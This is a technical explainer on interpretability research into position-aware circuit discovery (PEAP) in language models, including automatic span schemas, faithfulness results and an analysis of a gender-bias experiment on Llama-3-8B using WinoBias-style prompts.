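- For the value edge, it replaces *v<sub>t′</sub>* and leaves the attention weights alone.
- For the key edge, it replaces *k<sub>t′</sub>*, which changes the match *s<sub>tt′</sub>*, and runs the softmax again.
- For the query edge, it replaces *q<sub>t</sub>*, but only in the match with position *t′*, and runs the softmax again.

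With ẑ<sub>t</sub> for the recomputed output, the attribution score is

$$g = (\hat{z}_t - z_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_t} M.$$

Suppose a head at position 2 has an attention score of 2 with position 1 and 0 with its own position, which gives attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At full attention, the value at position 1 would add 4 to the logit difference, and the value at position 2 would add 1. If the value at position 1 is replaced with its counterfactual version, it adds nothing. Replacing only the key at position 1 lowers the score with that position from 2 to 0, and replacing only the query at position 2 lowers it to 1.

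| Ablated edge from position 1 | Attention weights | Head's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88, 0.12 | 3.64 | |
| Value | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.12 | −3.52 |
| Key | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.50 | −1.14 |
| Query | 0.73, 0.27 | 3.19 | −0.45 |

All three edges connect the same two positions in the same head, but their scores differ by a factor of almost eight. A small circuit might keep the value edge and leave out the query edge.

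PEAP computes the step through the attention head exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network. This avoids the problem EAP has with the softmax, which is almost flat when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

PEAP then builds the circuit with the same greedy construction as before, starting from the logits at the last position. The search can now move to earlier positions as well as earlier layers.

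### From tokens to spans

A position-specific score can only be averaged over prompts if the position has the same meaning in all of them. Greater-Than meets this condition because every prompt follows the same template and has 12 tokens. The IOI templates differ in wording and length, so the seventh token might be a verb in one prompt and a name in another.

Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema that divides every prompt in a dataset into the same ordered set of labelled spans. Their hand-written schema for IOI splits the example sentence into nine spans: "When", "Mary", "and", "John", "went", "to the store,", "John", "gave a drink" and "to". In another prompt the sixth span may be longer or shorter, but it still describes where the two people went or what they did.

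The method treats each span as a single position in an abstract graph. It scores an edge *e* of this graph by adding up the scores of the matching token edges in each prompt and averaging over the dataset *D*:

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

where *f<sub>x</sub>(e)* is the set of edges in prompt *x* that run between the same two components in the spans that *e* connects. After building a circuit in the abstract graph, the method converts it back to tokens for the faithfulness test. "To the store," has four tokens, so an edge between two components within that span becomes four edges. An attention edge from there to "gave a drink", which has three tokens, becomes twelve.

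The formula adds signed scores, so effects can still cancel out within a span of several tokens or between prompts. A schema with one span for the entire prompt would sum over all positions, as before. Very short spans avoid this but are harder to match across prompts with different wording.

The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues treat the two name orders of IOI as separate datasets with separate schemas. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so an edge from "Mary" to the first "John" is possible only in ABBA prompts, where "Mary" comes first. A schema could cover both orders by putting the two names in one span, but this would mix signals from the name the model should produce with signals from the name it should avoid.

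### Writing the schema automatically

Writing a schema by hand requires knowing both the task and something about how the model solves it. Haklay and colleagues instead use a second language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the schema. Claude reads three groups of five prompts, proposes a schema for each group, and merges the three proposals into one. If it can't apply the merged schema to at least 80% of the 15 prompts, the process starts again. Once a schema passes, Claude uses it to divide each prompt in the dataset. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not produce enough valid divisions.

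Claude sees only the text, so its spans may not fit the way the studied model processes the prompt. A second version of the pipeline therefore adds a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most influence the model's answer. The saliency of the token at position *t* is

$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \odot \nabla_{e_t} M \rVert,$$

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is the token's embedding and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A softmax turns the saliencies into shares that add up to 1, and the mask marks every token whose share is above average. For example, saliencies of 0.2, 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2 give shares of 12%, 43%, 13% and 32%. The average is 25%, so the mask marks the second and fourth tokens. Claude's instructions are to give a token its own span if the masks mark it, or others in the same role, in many prompts.

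Haklay and colleagues also tried finding the important tokens by patching embeddings and by adding up node scores at each position. Both methods gave similar schemas but needed counterfactual data, so the researchers kept the simpler method.

A division is valid if it contains every span in the right order and assigns each token to exactly one span. With the schemas used in the main experiments, 100% of divisions were valid on Greater-Than and between 92% and 100% on IOI. A valid division can still assign tokens to the wrong spans. A person who applied the same IOI schemas by hand agreed with between 82% and 96% of Claude's span assignments. The pipeline drops prompts with invalid divisions but keeps those with valid but wrong ones, because a program can't detect these errors.

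The pipeline isn't always reliable. Haklay and colleagues ran it three times for each setting and used the run with the highest validity. On IOI, only 14 of the 24 runs reached the required 90% validity, and the worst reached 48%. This selection shouldn't bias the faithfulness results much, since it depends only on whether the spans are well formed. To keep the comparison fair, they tested all circuits on the prompts that every selected run had divided validly.

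### Results on the two standard tasks

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, keeping only prompts that the full model answered correctly. They tested GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than, and Llama-3-8B only on IOI. Llama-3 got none of these Greater-Than prompts right because its tokenizer splits a year into three digits and one digit, while the prompt ends after two.

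In all three cases, positional circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than non-positional circuits. On Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues report similar faithfulness with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". They report the same advantage on a gender-bias test, where the curves have an unusual shape.

The choice of schema had a smaller effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from the automatic schemas were about as faithful as those from the hand-written one. In Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas' circuits appeared slightly more faithful, but Haklay and colleagues report in their appendix that the difference was not significant. They suggest that a schema designed around GPT-2 small may not suit the larger model.

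In the Greater-Than task, the choice of a single span can affect how faithful a circuit is. The hand-written schema and the one that used the saliency mask both split the start year into two spans, "17" and "41". Without the mask, Claude put all four digits in one span. The circuits from that schema were less faithful at small sizes but more faithful at larger ones.

The first result is probably due to the counterfactual, which changes 1741 to 1701. The two prompts are identical up to and including "17", and each position in these models can only read from itself and earlier ones, so all activations up to that point are identical too. Ablating an edge between two components at "17" therefore replaces an activation with an exact copy and changes nothing. When the year is a single span, including an edge between two components at "41" also includes the same edge at "17". Both edges count toward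 the circuit's size, but only the one at "41" has an effect. This doesn't explain why the single span did better in large circuits.

### How much of the saving comes from counting

The claim that positional circuits are smaller depends on what counts as an edge. The graph of a positional circuit contains each ordinary edge once per position, plus the attention edges between positions. A Greater-Than prompt has 12 tokens, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 32,491 = 389,892 ordinary edges. Each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, which gives 78 pairs. With 144 heads and three edges per head for each pair, this adds 33,696 edges, for a total of 423,588. The total that Haklay and colleagues list for this task contains a misprint, but its digits are consistent with this calculation. Their average of about 593,000 edges for IOI prompts with the ABBA order is also consistent with prompts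 of 16 or 17 tokens.

A non-positional circuit must include the same edges at all positions. If edges are counted separately at each position, each edge in such a circuit counts as 12 in a Greater-Than prompt. A positional circuit that uses each of those edges at only one position is a twelfth of the size, even though it involves the same connections between components. Similarly, the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 18% of the heads but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs, because it uses its heads only at certain positions.

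On Greater-Than, part of the reduction in circuit size comes from the prompts. The original and the counterfactual differ only from the eighth token onwards, so when the replacement values come from the counterfactual, at least seven of the twelve copies of each ordinary edge can't affect the result. Any method that can drop these copies makes the circuit less than half the size without changing the result.

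A twelvefold saving is just over one order of magnitude. If the positional circuit is smaller by more than that, it must also contain fewer distinct connections, which would be evidence that the search chose them better. (This leaves attention edges aside. Each head has 234 of them in a 12-token prompt, and the saving from counting alone would be larger if a non-positional circuit has to pay for all of these.)

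Every non-positional circuit is also a positional circuit that uses each edge at every token position, so the best positional circuit of a given size can't be worse than the best non-positional one when both sizes are measured on the same scale. The experiments show that a greedy search with approximate scores can find the better circuits, which is less obvious.

The per-position count may exaggerate the difference for people who want a short explanation. Naming one of 32,491 edges takes about 15 bits, while naming one of 423,588 takes about 19 because the name must include the edge's position. By this rough measure, describing a positional circuit with 1,000 edges takes as many bits as describing a non-positional one with about 1,250. By the per-position count, it is only as large as a non-positional circuit with 83 edges. The positional description is still more informative because it shows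 at which token each step happens.

### Whether a finer choice can overfit

A positional search on Greater-Than chooses from 13 times as many edges as a non-positional one. With more candidates, a high score is more likely to reflect accidents of the prompts used in the search. Haklay and colleagues use a separate test set, which guards against accidents of individual prompts, such as an unusual name. Their method also limits the risk because it ranks edges by an average over 500 prompts and doesn't adjust the circuit to maximise faithfulness.

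The test prompts come from the same templates as the search prompts. In Greater-Than, the start year always ends at the eighth token. A circuit could depend on that position and still score perfectly on the test set, then fail on a sentence where the year appears earlier. The IOI schema is somewhat safer because its spans cover 15 templates. A stricter test would be to find the circuit on some templates and measure its faithfulness on others.

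*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies PEAP to language models that rate text, with the expected rating as the metric. It reports that the circuits are faithful and remain stable when the data are resampled and when the prompt's instructions are paraphrased. This suggests that positional circuits need not depend on one exact wording, though rating is a different task from IOI and Greater-Than.

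Requiring stable edges may also be too strict. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy a token from earlier in the sequence, varying how common the tokens were and running three searches for each condition. The circuits contained different edges even under the same condition, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. They conclude that the differences in edges come mostly from the search, and recommend testing each circuit on every condition and keeping the edges that most runs select.

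Their circuits were non-positional, and they explicitly leave open whether the model uses different computations at different positions. The same test, finding a circuit on one set of templates and trying it on another, would still suit positional circuits. If the circuit works on the second set, its choice of positions isn't just an accident of the first. If it fails, the positional detail reflects the templates at least as much as the model.

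### Positions in other methods

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) scored components at specific positions before PEAP did. Their method, AtP\*, is a variant of attribution patching for nodes in large models. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, because each neuron counts once per token. Patching them all exactly isn't practical, so AtP\* estimates every node's effect and then patches the most promising ones exactly.

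AtP\* corrects two errors in these estimates. The first comes from the flat softmax, which AtP\* handles as PEAP does, by recomputing the attention weights exactly. The second is unrelated to token positions and arises when a node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect changes the estimate to 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the node looks irrelevant. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

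A head's output is linear in its attention weights, so without this second correction the AtP\* estimate for a key on a single prompt equals the sum of PEAP's scores for all the edges that leave that key. AtP\* can therefore show that the key at "Mary" matters, but not which later token attends to it. If the key helps at one token and hurts at another, the two effects can cancel out. PEAP scores them separately, but it has many more edges to score. Haklay and colleagues also point out that AtP\* had been tested only on fully aligned templates, and not as a way to build circuits.

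Attribution graphs avoid the need to align token positions across prompts by explaining one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds them in a replacement model, which swaps the MLPs for a more interpretable cross-layer transcoder. The nodes are features at particular tokens. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that these graphs freeze the attention. They can show what a head carried from "Mary" to the last token, but not why it attended to "Mary". PEAP's query and key edges are meant to explain that attention.

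The graphs also grow with prompt length, and recent work often merges positions again to keep the graphs readable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses one set of nodes per conversational turn instead of one per token. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools graphs over different phrasings of the same fact by adding up each feature's scores over all tokens and discarding features that move in opposite directions across phrasings.

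Merging positions brings back the risk that scores cancel. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, sums signed scores over positions and acknowledges that a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another can end up with a small edge score. The merged graph is stored with a map of where each feature was active, so readers can at least see where the feature might act.

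A newer method for single prompts, ACC++ (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*), does explain attention. It starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it takes the token the head attends from and the token it attends to, and looks for the signals responsible for that attention. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction to which the head's queries or keys respond. ACC++ removes the most important signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold, adds those signals to the circuit as edges, and repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them. It needs neither a counterfactual prompt nor a replacement model.

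On IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges. These numbers aren't comparable with PEAP's, because each edge here is a single direction and the selection test uses attention weights instead of the logit difference. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP's signal.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 small for prompts in both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, then grouped similar circuits. The circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each order. Both groups use the same name mover head (head 9 in layer 9), but it receives very different signals at the same token. In BABA prompts, several earlier heads mark the correct name as the second item of a pair. In ABBA prompts, where that name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals,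 and the researchers consider them only suggestive.

The split gives a second reason, besides the direction of the edges, to keep the name orders apart in GPT-2 small. The mechanism seems to differ between the two orders, so a pooled circuit would mix two ways of finding the name. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, so a schema that pools all 15 wordings would average over different circuits even if every span lined up.

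## A gender-bias test where small circuits are right and the full model is wrong

Haklay and colleagues also tested their positional circuits on a task where Llama-3-8B shows gender bias. As the circuit grows, soft faithfulness falls well below 0 before climbing towards 1. Around the low point, the circuits often correctly answer questions that the full model gets wrong.

### The sentences

The task is coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark for it called WinoBias. Each of its 3,160 sentences names two people by occupation and refers to one of them with a pronoun. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the more common gender in that person's occupation, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested did better on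 the pro-stereotypical sentences, by an average of 21.1 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall).

Grammar alone settles some of the sentences. In "The accountant met the janitor and wished her well", an example from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), "her" has to be the janitor. Other sentences require knowledge of the world, as in Haklay and colleagues' example, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them." "She" is the doctor, since people give away what they have too much of. If the sentence ended with "because she might like them", "she" would be the nurse.

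They filled 33 pairs of such templates, in which the occupations have no bearing on the answer, with 32 occupations stereotyped as female or male. The female list includes nurse, librarian and secretary, and the male list includes lawyer, mechanic and sheriff. (The male list has "physician" but not "doctor", so the apple sentence is apparently only an illustration.) After each sentence they added "The pronoun she refers to the", or the same with "he", and let the model continue.

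This gives eight sets of prompts. The sets are labeled by whether the right answer goes against the stereotype (Anti) or agrees with it (Pro), whether the pronoun is female or male, and whether the right answer is the first-named person (I) or the second (II). The table shows how often Llama-3-8B named each person.

| Set | Example | Right answer | Named the right person | Named the other person |
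|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Female-I | Doctor to nurse, "she had too many" | Doctor | 34.5% | 64.8% |
| Anti-Female-II | Nurse to doctor, "she might like them" | Doctor | 29.2% | 69.5% |
| Pro-Female-I | Nurse to doctor, "she had too many" | Nurse | 81.6% | 17.0% |
| Pro-Female-II | Doctor to nurse, "she might like them" | Nurse | 75.9% | 23.2% |
| Anti-Male-I | Nurse to doctor, "he had too many" | Nurse | 51.9% | 47.4% |
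| Anti-Male-II | Doctor to nurse, "he might like them" | Nurse | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| Pro-Male-I | Doctor to nurse, "he had too many" | Doctor | 79.2% | 19.3% |
| Pro-Male-II | Nurse to doctor, "he might like them" | Doctor | 61.7% | 37.8% |

Averaged over the eight sets, the model named the right person 56% of the time and the person who fits the stereotype 68% of the time, so the pronoun's gender predicts the model's answer better than the meaning of the sentence does.

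Stereotypes have a stronger effect with "she" than with "he" in most of these comparisons. In a related test on WinoBias sentences, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of this model, had the highest miscalibration for female pronouns, meaning its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy there.

WinoBias is old, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that recent models may have seen it in training. But memorised answers would have raised the model's accuracy, which was only 34.5% on the first set, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two people.

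### Which prompts the experiment uses

The main experiment uses only those Anti-Female-I prompts on which the model gave the biased answer, because Haklay and colleagues wanted to find the components responsible for biased predictions. They repeat the experiment with Anti-Female-II in an appendix.

Some of the wrong answers in this set may not be due to bias. The Pro-Male-I set has the same sentences with "he" in place of "she", and the model still names the wrong person in 19.3% of them. Replacing the pronoun therefore corrects at least 70% of the errors (45.5 of 64.8 percentage points). The other 30% may come from difficulty with the sentences themselves.

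### Reading a score when the full model is wrong

The metric is the logit of the correct occupation minus the logit of the biased one. On every selected prompt, the biased answer is the full model's top token, so the full model's logit difference is always negative. Soft faithfulness divides the circuit's difference by this negative number, so a circuit that favors the correct occupation gets a negative score. If the full model's average difference is −2, the scores are as follows.

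| Circuit's logit difference | Soft faithfulness | The circuit |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | is more biased than the model |
| −2 | 1 | is as biased as the model |
| −1 | 0.5 | is biased, but less so |
| 0 | 0 | has no preference |
| +3 | −1.5 | prefers the correct answer |

A circuit with a negative score on this test prefers the right occupation, whereas on IOI it prefers the wrong name. Overshoot also means something different here, because a circuit that scores above 1 does worse on the task than the full model. A circuit that answers every question correctly is unfaithful, because the full model gets some wrong.

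Hard faithfulness on these prompts is the share on which the circuit also gives the biased answer. A circuit scores 0 whether it always names the right person or always produces an unrelated word. The main results for this task show only hard faithfulness, so the reversal doesn't appear there. In the appendix, Haklay and colleagues add the soft scores and a second line showing how often the circuit gives the correct answer.

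### The ablation

The counterfactual for an Anti-Male prompt could be an Anti-Female prompt or a Pro-Female one, among others. Haklay and colleagues point out that each of these would isolate only some bias-specific part of the circuit that resolves pronouns. They therefore used mean ablation in both the search and the test, averaging over 16 prompts that covered all four combinations of stereotype and pronoun. They consider this more likely to recover the full coreference circuit.

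The prompts are meant to reveal what makes the model biased, while this ablation is meant to reveal everything the model uses to resolve a pronoun. The search grows the circuit back from the logits by absolute score, so it can find both edges that support "doctor" and edges that support "nurse", and treats them the same if their effects are equally large.

The graph is much bigger than in the GPT-2 experiments. It has separate edges for each token position, about 33.8 million in total for an average prompt in this task. A circuit of 2,000 edges, near the small end of most of the plotted curves, contains less than 0.01% of them.

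### The curve

The score is not yet strongly negative in the smallest circuits, but it falls sharply as the circuit grows. Haklay and colleagues saw this in all three runs of their pipeline and with every schema (the division of the prompts into labelled spans), including the one they wrote by hand. Judging by the scales of their plots, the low point was around −3 in one run and around −1.5 in the other two. On the Anti-Female-II set, it was around −2.

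Near the score's lowest point, the circuits often gave the correct answer as their top token, so the change affected more than the comparison of two logits. As the circuits grew further, the score rose again and biased answers became more frequent. The effect was stronger in the circuits that distinguish token positions.

The curve for the hand-written schema had much the same shape as the others but lay further to the left, which Haklay and colleagues take as a sign that the schema finds important components earlier. The schema also generally had the best hard faithfulness, although they say the shape of the curves makes it difficult to name a best method. A method whose circuits start giving the correct answer at a smaller size looks worse at that size than a method whose circuits don't do anything yet.

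The depth of the drop roughly shows how closely balanced the model's answer is. If contributions simply add up, the earlier formula for the highest possible score, *P*/(*P* − *N*), gives the lowest possible score here, because the harmful contributions (*N*) outweigh the helpful ones (*P*). A score of −1.5 then requires *P* to be at least 60% of *N*, and a score of −3 requires at least 75%. So if contributions are roughly additive, the model contains considerable support for the right answer on prompts it gets wrong.

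### The proposed explanation

Haklay and colleagues suggest that the circuit includes mixed-role components, which influence both the correct and the biased answer. They call this only "one plausible explanation" and leave the analysis of individual components to future work, so the experiment doesn't test it.

Mixed-role components don't produce such a curve by themselves. A single component might add 3 to the logit difference because of the sentence's meaning and subtract 5 because of the stereotype. Adding it to the circuit moves the difference from 0 to −2 and soft faithfulness directly from 0 to 1. The score falls first only if the helpful part of the component's output takes effect before the harmful part.

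That could happen because the search adds edges one at a time. One later component might use the first component's output to identify who had too many apples, while another uses it to match "she" with "nurse". If the search adds the edge to the former component first, the circuit gets the +3 before the −5.

Token positions could separate the two effects in a similar way. Perhaps an edge helps at "had too many of them" and hurts at "she". A non-positional circuit has to include both copies of the edge at once, so its score jumps to 1. If a positional circuit includes the helpful copy first, its score drops to −1.5 before it reaches 1. This would explain why the effect is stronger when the search separates positions. It also means a component may both help and hurt over the whole prompt but do only one of these at each position.

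### Separate parts for the task and the bias

The same curve can arise without any mixed-role component. (This alternative and those that follow are inferences from the experiment's design, and Haklay and colleagues don't discuss them.) Suppose one part of the model does the task and contributes +3, and a separate part carries the bias and contributes −5. The full model's logit difference is then −2. A circuit with only the task part scores 3/−2 = −1.5, and adding the bias part brings the score to 1.

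The weak point of this explanation is the order. If each part were a single edge, a search by absolute score would add the −5 first, and faithfulness would go from 2.5 to 1 without ever being negative. The order works out if the bias is spread over many small edges. Suppose there are ten of them, each contributing −0.5, while the task part is still a single edge with +3. The task edge now has the largest absolute score, and the curve looks like this:

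| Bias edges added after the task edge | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Soft faithfulness | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

This reproduces the sudden drop and the slow rise, with a ranking that is exactly right about the effect of every edge.

Bias in real models may not be that diffuse. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier studies that found biased attention mostly in the middle and late layers, and pronounced stereotyped behaviour in only a small subset of heads. These findings fit well with the idea of a separate part for the bias but seem to count against a diffuse bias. However, a few heads can have many edges. If edges are counted as in GPT-2 small, a single head in the last layer of Llama-3-8B receives 3,072 of them at every token position. The bias could therefore be in a few heads and still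 enter the circuit through many edges with small scores.

The bias part could also appear late because it works only once it is complete. To prefer "nurse", the model has to combine the pronoun's gender with the occupation's associations, which is an AND relation in the sense of Chen and colleagues. If the score of just one edge were underestimated, the whole path would stay inactive until the circuit was large. The task part might have the same weakness, so this explanation works only if the bias path is longer or more poorly scored.

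### Prompts chosen for their errors

Alternatively, the result may have more to do with the choice of prompts than with how the model is organised. The test contains only prompts that the full model gets wrong, so a circuit that changes the answer can only correct it or replace it with an unrelated word. The full model may have been close to a tie on many of these prompts. In that case, almost any disturbance would correct some of the answers, and running only a small circuit is a very large disturbance.

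A disturbance with no consistent direction could account for some of the correct answers, but it doesn't easily explain the negative average, because it changes individual answers without moving the average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are −1 and −3, and the ablation raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2. The circuit's differences are then +1 and −5. Half of its answers are now right, but the average is still −2 and soft faithfulness is still 1.

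A milder version is regression to the mean. Some of the errors may depend on quirks of particular prompts, and a small circuit may lose the model's sensitivity to them and behave more as the model does on Anti-Female prompts in general. But the model gets about 65% of those prompts wrong, so its average logit difference on all of them is probably negative too, and the score would move towards 0 without crossing it.

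To reach −1.5, the average has to move towards the right answer by two and a half times the model's own margin. If the model prefers the biased answer by only 0.2 on average, a shift of 0.5 is enough. Haklay and colleagues report how often the model is wrong, but not by how much, so a small systematic shift remains possible, and the ablation could cause it.

### What the averaged activations contain

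The mean ablation averages over 16 prompts, half containing "she" and the other half presumably "he", so the average carries little information about the pronoun's gender. A small circuit without the edges for that information has no gender cue, so it can't match "she" with "nurse". Ablation is supposed to work this way, since the bias should be absent until the circuit contains its source. But the result is misleading if the average removes the gender cue while keeping the information needed for the right answer.

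That may well be the case here. In all four sets marked I, the correct answer is the first-named person. Haklay and colleagues don't say whether the 16 prompts they averaged over came from sets I and II together or only from the group they were testing. If they came only from that group, anything inside the model that represents "the first-named person" is the same across the prompts, and averaging preserves it. The effects of gender largely cancel out, because stereotypes favour the first-named person in the Pro prompts and the second-named person in the Anti prompts.

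The averaged activations would then supply part of the solution from outside the circuit. The circuit might only have to copy the occupation at the position they indicate, and it would look as if it had understood the sentence. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem in IOI by averaging over sentences with three unrelated names.

The error rates allow a rough check of this idea. On average across the four sets marked I, the model names the first-named person 62% of the time and the second-named person 37%. Its internal signals on these prompts probably lean towards the first, which is the right answer. Across the four sets marked II, it names the second-named person 51% of the time and the first-named person 48%. The lean towards the right answer, now the second-named person, is very slight, yet the curves for Anti-Female-II also fall to around −2. The leftover signal therefore seems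 to explain the first group better than the second, to the extent that shares of answers reflect logits.

A fixed preference for certain occupations could also push a circuit's score below 0. In every Anti-Female prompt, the correct answer belongs to the male list and the biased answer to the female one. A circuit whose output doesn't depend on the sentence but slightly favours lawyers and mechanics over nurses and librarians would therefore score below 0 on both sets. Over the eight sets, the full model names people from the female list 55% of the time and people from the male list 44%, so it doesn't show such a preference. But the output of a mostly ablated model can differ from the average of the model's normal outputs. Sixteen prompts are also a small sample for 32 occupations, so the average may retain traces of particular occupations, as it may with names in IOI.

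### Experiments that could decide

Several of these explanations make different predictions, and some of the tests take little compute. The simplest is to score the empty circuit, in which averaged activations replace all of the model's own. If its logit difference already favours the male list, the circuit does not cause part of the drop.

Testing random circuits of the same size would show how much any small circuit changes the answers. The random circuits would have to be connected and include paths from both occupations, because a circuit that gets no input from the occupations can't meaningfully choose between them. If the random circuits give the right answer as often as the circuits the search found, the cause is probably the selection of prompts or the averaged activations. If they don't, the edges that the search ranks highly must contribute something specific.

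One could also run the same circuits on the 34.5% of Anti-Female-I prompts that the model gets right. The full model's logit difference is positive on these prompts, so the score has its usual meaning. If the bias enters late, small circuits should prefer the correct answer more strongly than the model does and score above 1. If small circuits merely disturb close decisions, they should change some of the correct answers to biased ones.

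The Anti-Male sets are another check because their correct answers come from the female list. Small circuits would be more biased on these sets if they had a fixed preference for the male list, but would again be correct if the part that does the task enters the circuit before the part that causes the bias. Computing the averages over sets I and II together could test the leftover signal, since neither position would always be correct. Averaging over "she" prompts alone would preserve the gender cue in the components outside the circuit, so the drop should shrink if it depends on losing that cue.

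None of these tests can tell mixed-role components from separate ones. For that, one has to measure the effect of individual components on the task and on the bias. Let *L*<sub>pro</sub> be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong person on Pro prompts, and *L*<sub>anti</sub> the same on Anti prompts, without leaving out the prompts that the model gets right or wrong. Then

$$\text{task} = \frac{L_{\text{pro}} + L_{\text{anti}}}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{L_{\text{pro}} - L_{\text{anti}}}{2}.$$

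In the example with contributions of 3 and 5, the stereotype works against the right answer on Anti prompts and for it on Pro prompts, so *L*<sub>anti</sub> is 3 − 5 = −2 and *L*<sub>pro</sub> is 3 + 5 = 8. From these values, the formulas give a task part of 3 and a bias part of 5. Ablating a component that serves only the task would lower the task part, ablating one that carries only the bias would lower the bias part, and ablating a mixed-role component would lower both. The ablation should be done separately at each token position, because a component that does different things at different words could otherwise seem to have a mixed role. Self-repair could also hide part of either effect, so it would help to repeat the measurement inside circuits of several sizes, including those near the low point of the curve.

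## Components that serve both a task and a bias

Haklay and colleagues suggested that mixed-role components might explain the WinoBias curve but didn't look for any. Other researchers have compared the parts of a model that produce biased answers with the parts that produce correct ones. Their experiments bear on three claims. The first is that the circuits for the task and the bias share components. The second is that a single component carries both signals, so ablating it weakens both. The third and strongest is that nobody can remove one signal without also removing the other.

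Two circuits can share a component that carries neither signal, such as a head that only marks where the sentence's subject is. Two signals can also pass through the same component and still be separable. Suppose a model continues both "The woman said that" and "The nurse said that" with "she", the first because of what "woman" means and the second because of a stereotype. In both prompts, one head carries the gender information to the last token. Its output has two numbers that sum to the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

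| | Output for "woman" | Output for "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Model B | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |

In both models, ablating the head removes the preference for "she" from both prompts. In model A, setting only the second number to zero removes the preference for "nurse" but keeps it for "woman". This doesn't work in model B, because the stereotype and the definition produce the same kind of signal. It might still be possible to separate them earlier in model B, at the components that first turn "nurse" into a feminine signal. Showing that two signals are inseparable therefore takes much more evidence than a single ablation that removes both.

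### What each test can show

The simplest test compares the edges of two circuits, usually by their Jaccard similarity (intersection over union), which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction *s* of their edges, their similarity is *s*/(2 − *s*), so sharing two thirds gives 0.5. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of the model's edges would share about 5% of their own edges, for a similarity of about 0.026. A high similarity supports the claim that the circuits share components but doesn't show what the shared edges carry. A low similarity is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since Makou and colleagues found circuits that had different edges but worked on each other's prompts.

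Cross-task faithfulness measures how faithful a circuit found on one task is on another. A high score shows that the circuit contains enough of the model to do the second task. It could use the same edges for both tasks or different ones, especially if the circuit is large. Comparing it with random circuits of the same size helps to check whether almost any circuit that large could do the second task.

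Ablation comes closest to testing whether components serve both a task and a bias, but a drop in both task performance and bias doesn't prove that they do. The model may need the ablated components for almost any answer. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what else the ablation damages.

### Stereotyped and factual gender

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far. This benchmark separates stereotyped gender ("nurse" and "she") from factual gender ("woman" and "she"). Each prompt gives the model one kind of gender information, and the model must supply another. The five kinds are pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", first names, nouns with a definite gender such as "sister", and stereotyped occupations or traits. Of the 20 possible combinations, the eight that involve a stereotype count as stereotyped and the other twelve as factual.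 The full benchmark has 91,490 prompts, of which the experiments use 6,992.

Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. They focused on prompts that ask for a pronoun ("The nurse is nice, isn't") or a gender ("The sister identifies as"), because the models assigned very low probabilities to the expected answers for other prompts. They enlarged each circuit in steps of 10,000 edges until it recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains less than 1% of either model's edges, and a circuit of 100,000 contains less than 7%.

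The stereotyped and factual circuits shared many edges and largely worked on each other's prompts. In Llama, the circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped subject reached a faithfulness of 1.0 on the factual task of naming the gender that goes with a pronoun, higher than the circuit found on that task. This can happen because the search stopped enlarging each circuit once its faithfulness passed 80%, so a circuit from another task can be larger and score higher.

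The kind of answer a prompt asked for had only a modest effect on faithfulness. Circuits for naming a gender had an average faithfulness of 77.2% on prompts that asked for a gender and 72.9% on prompts that asked for a pronoun. Circuits found with nouns such as "sister" transferred best, possibly because these nouns were the most varied, and those found with first names transferred worst.

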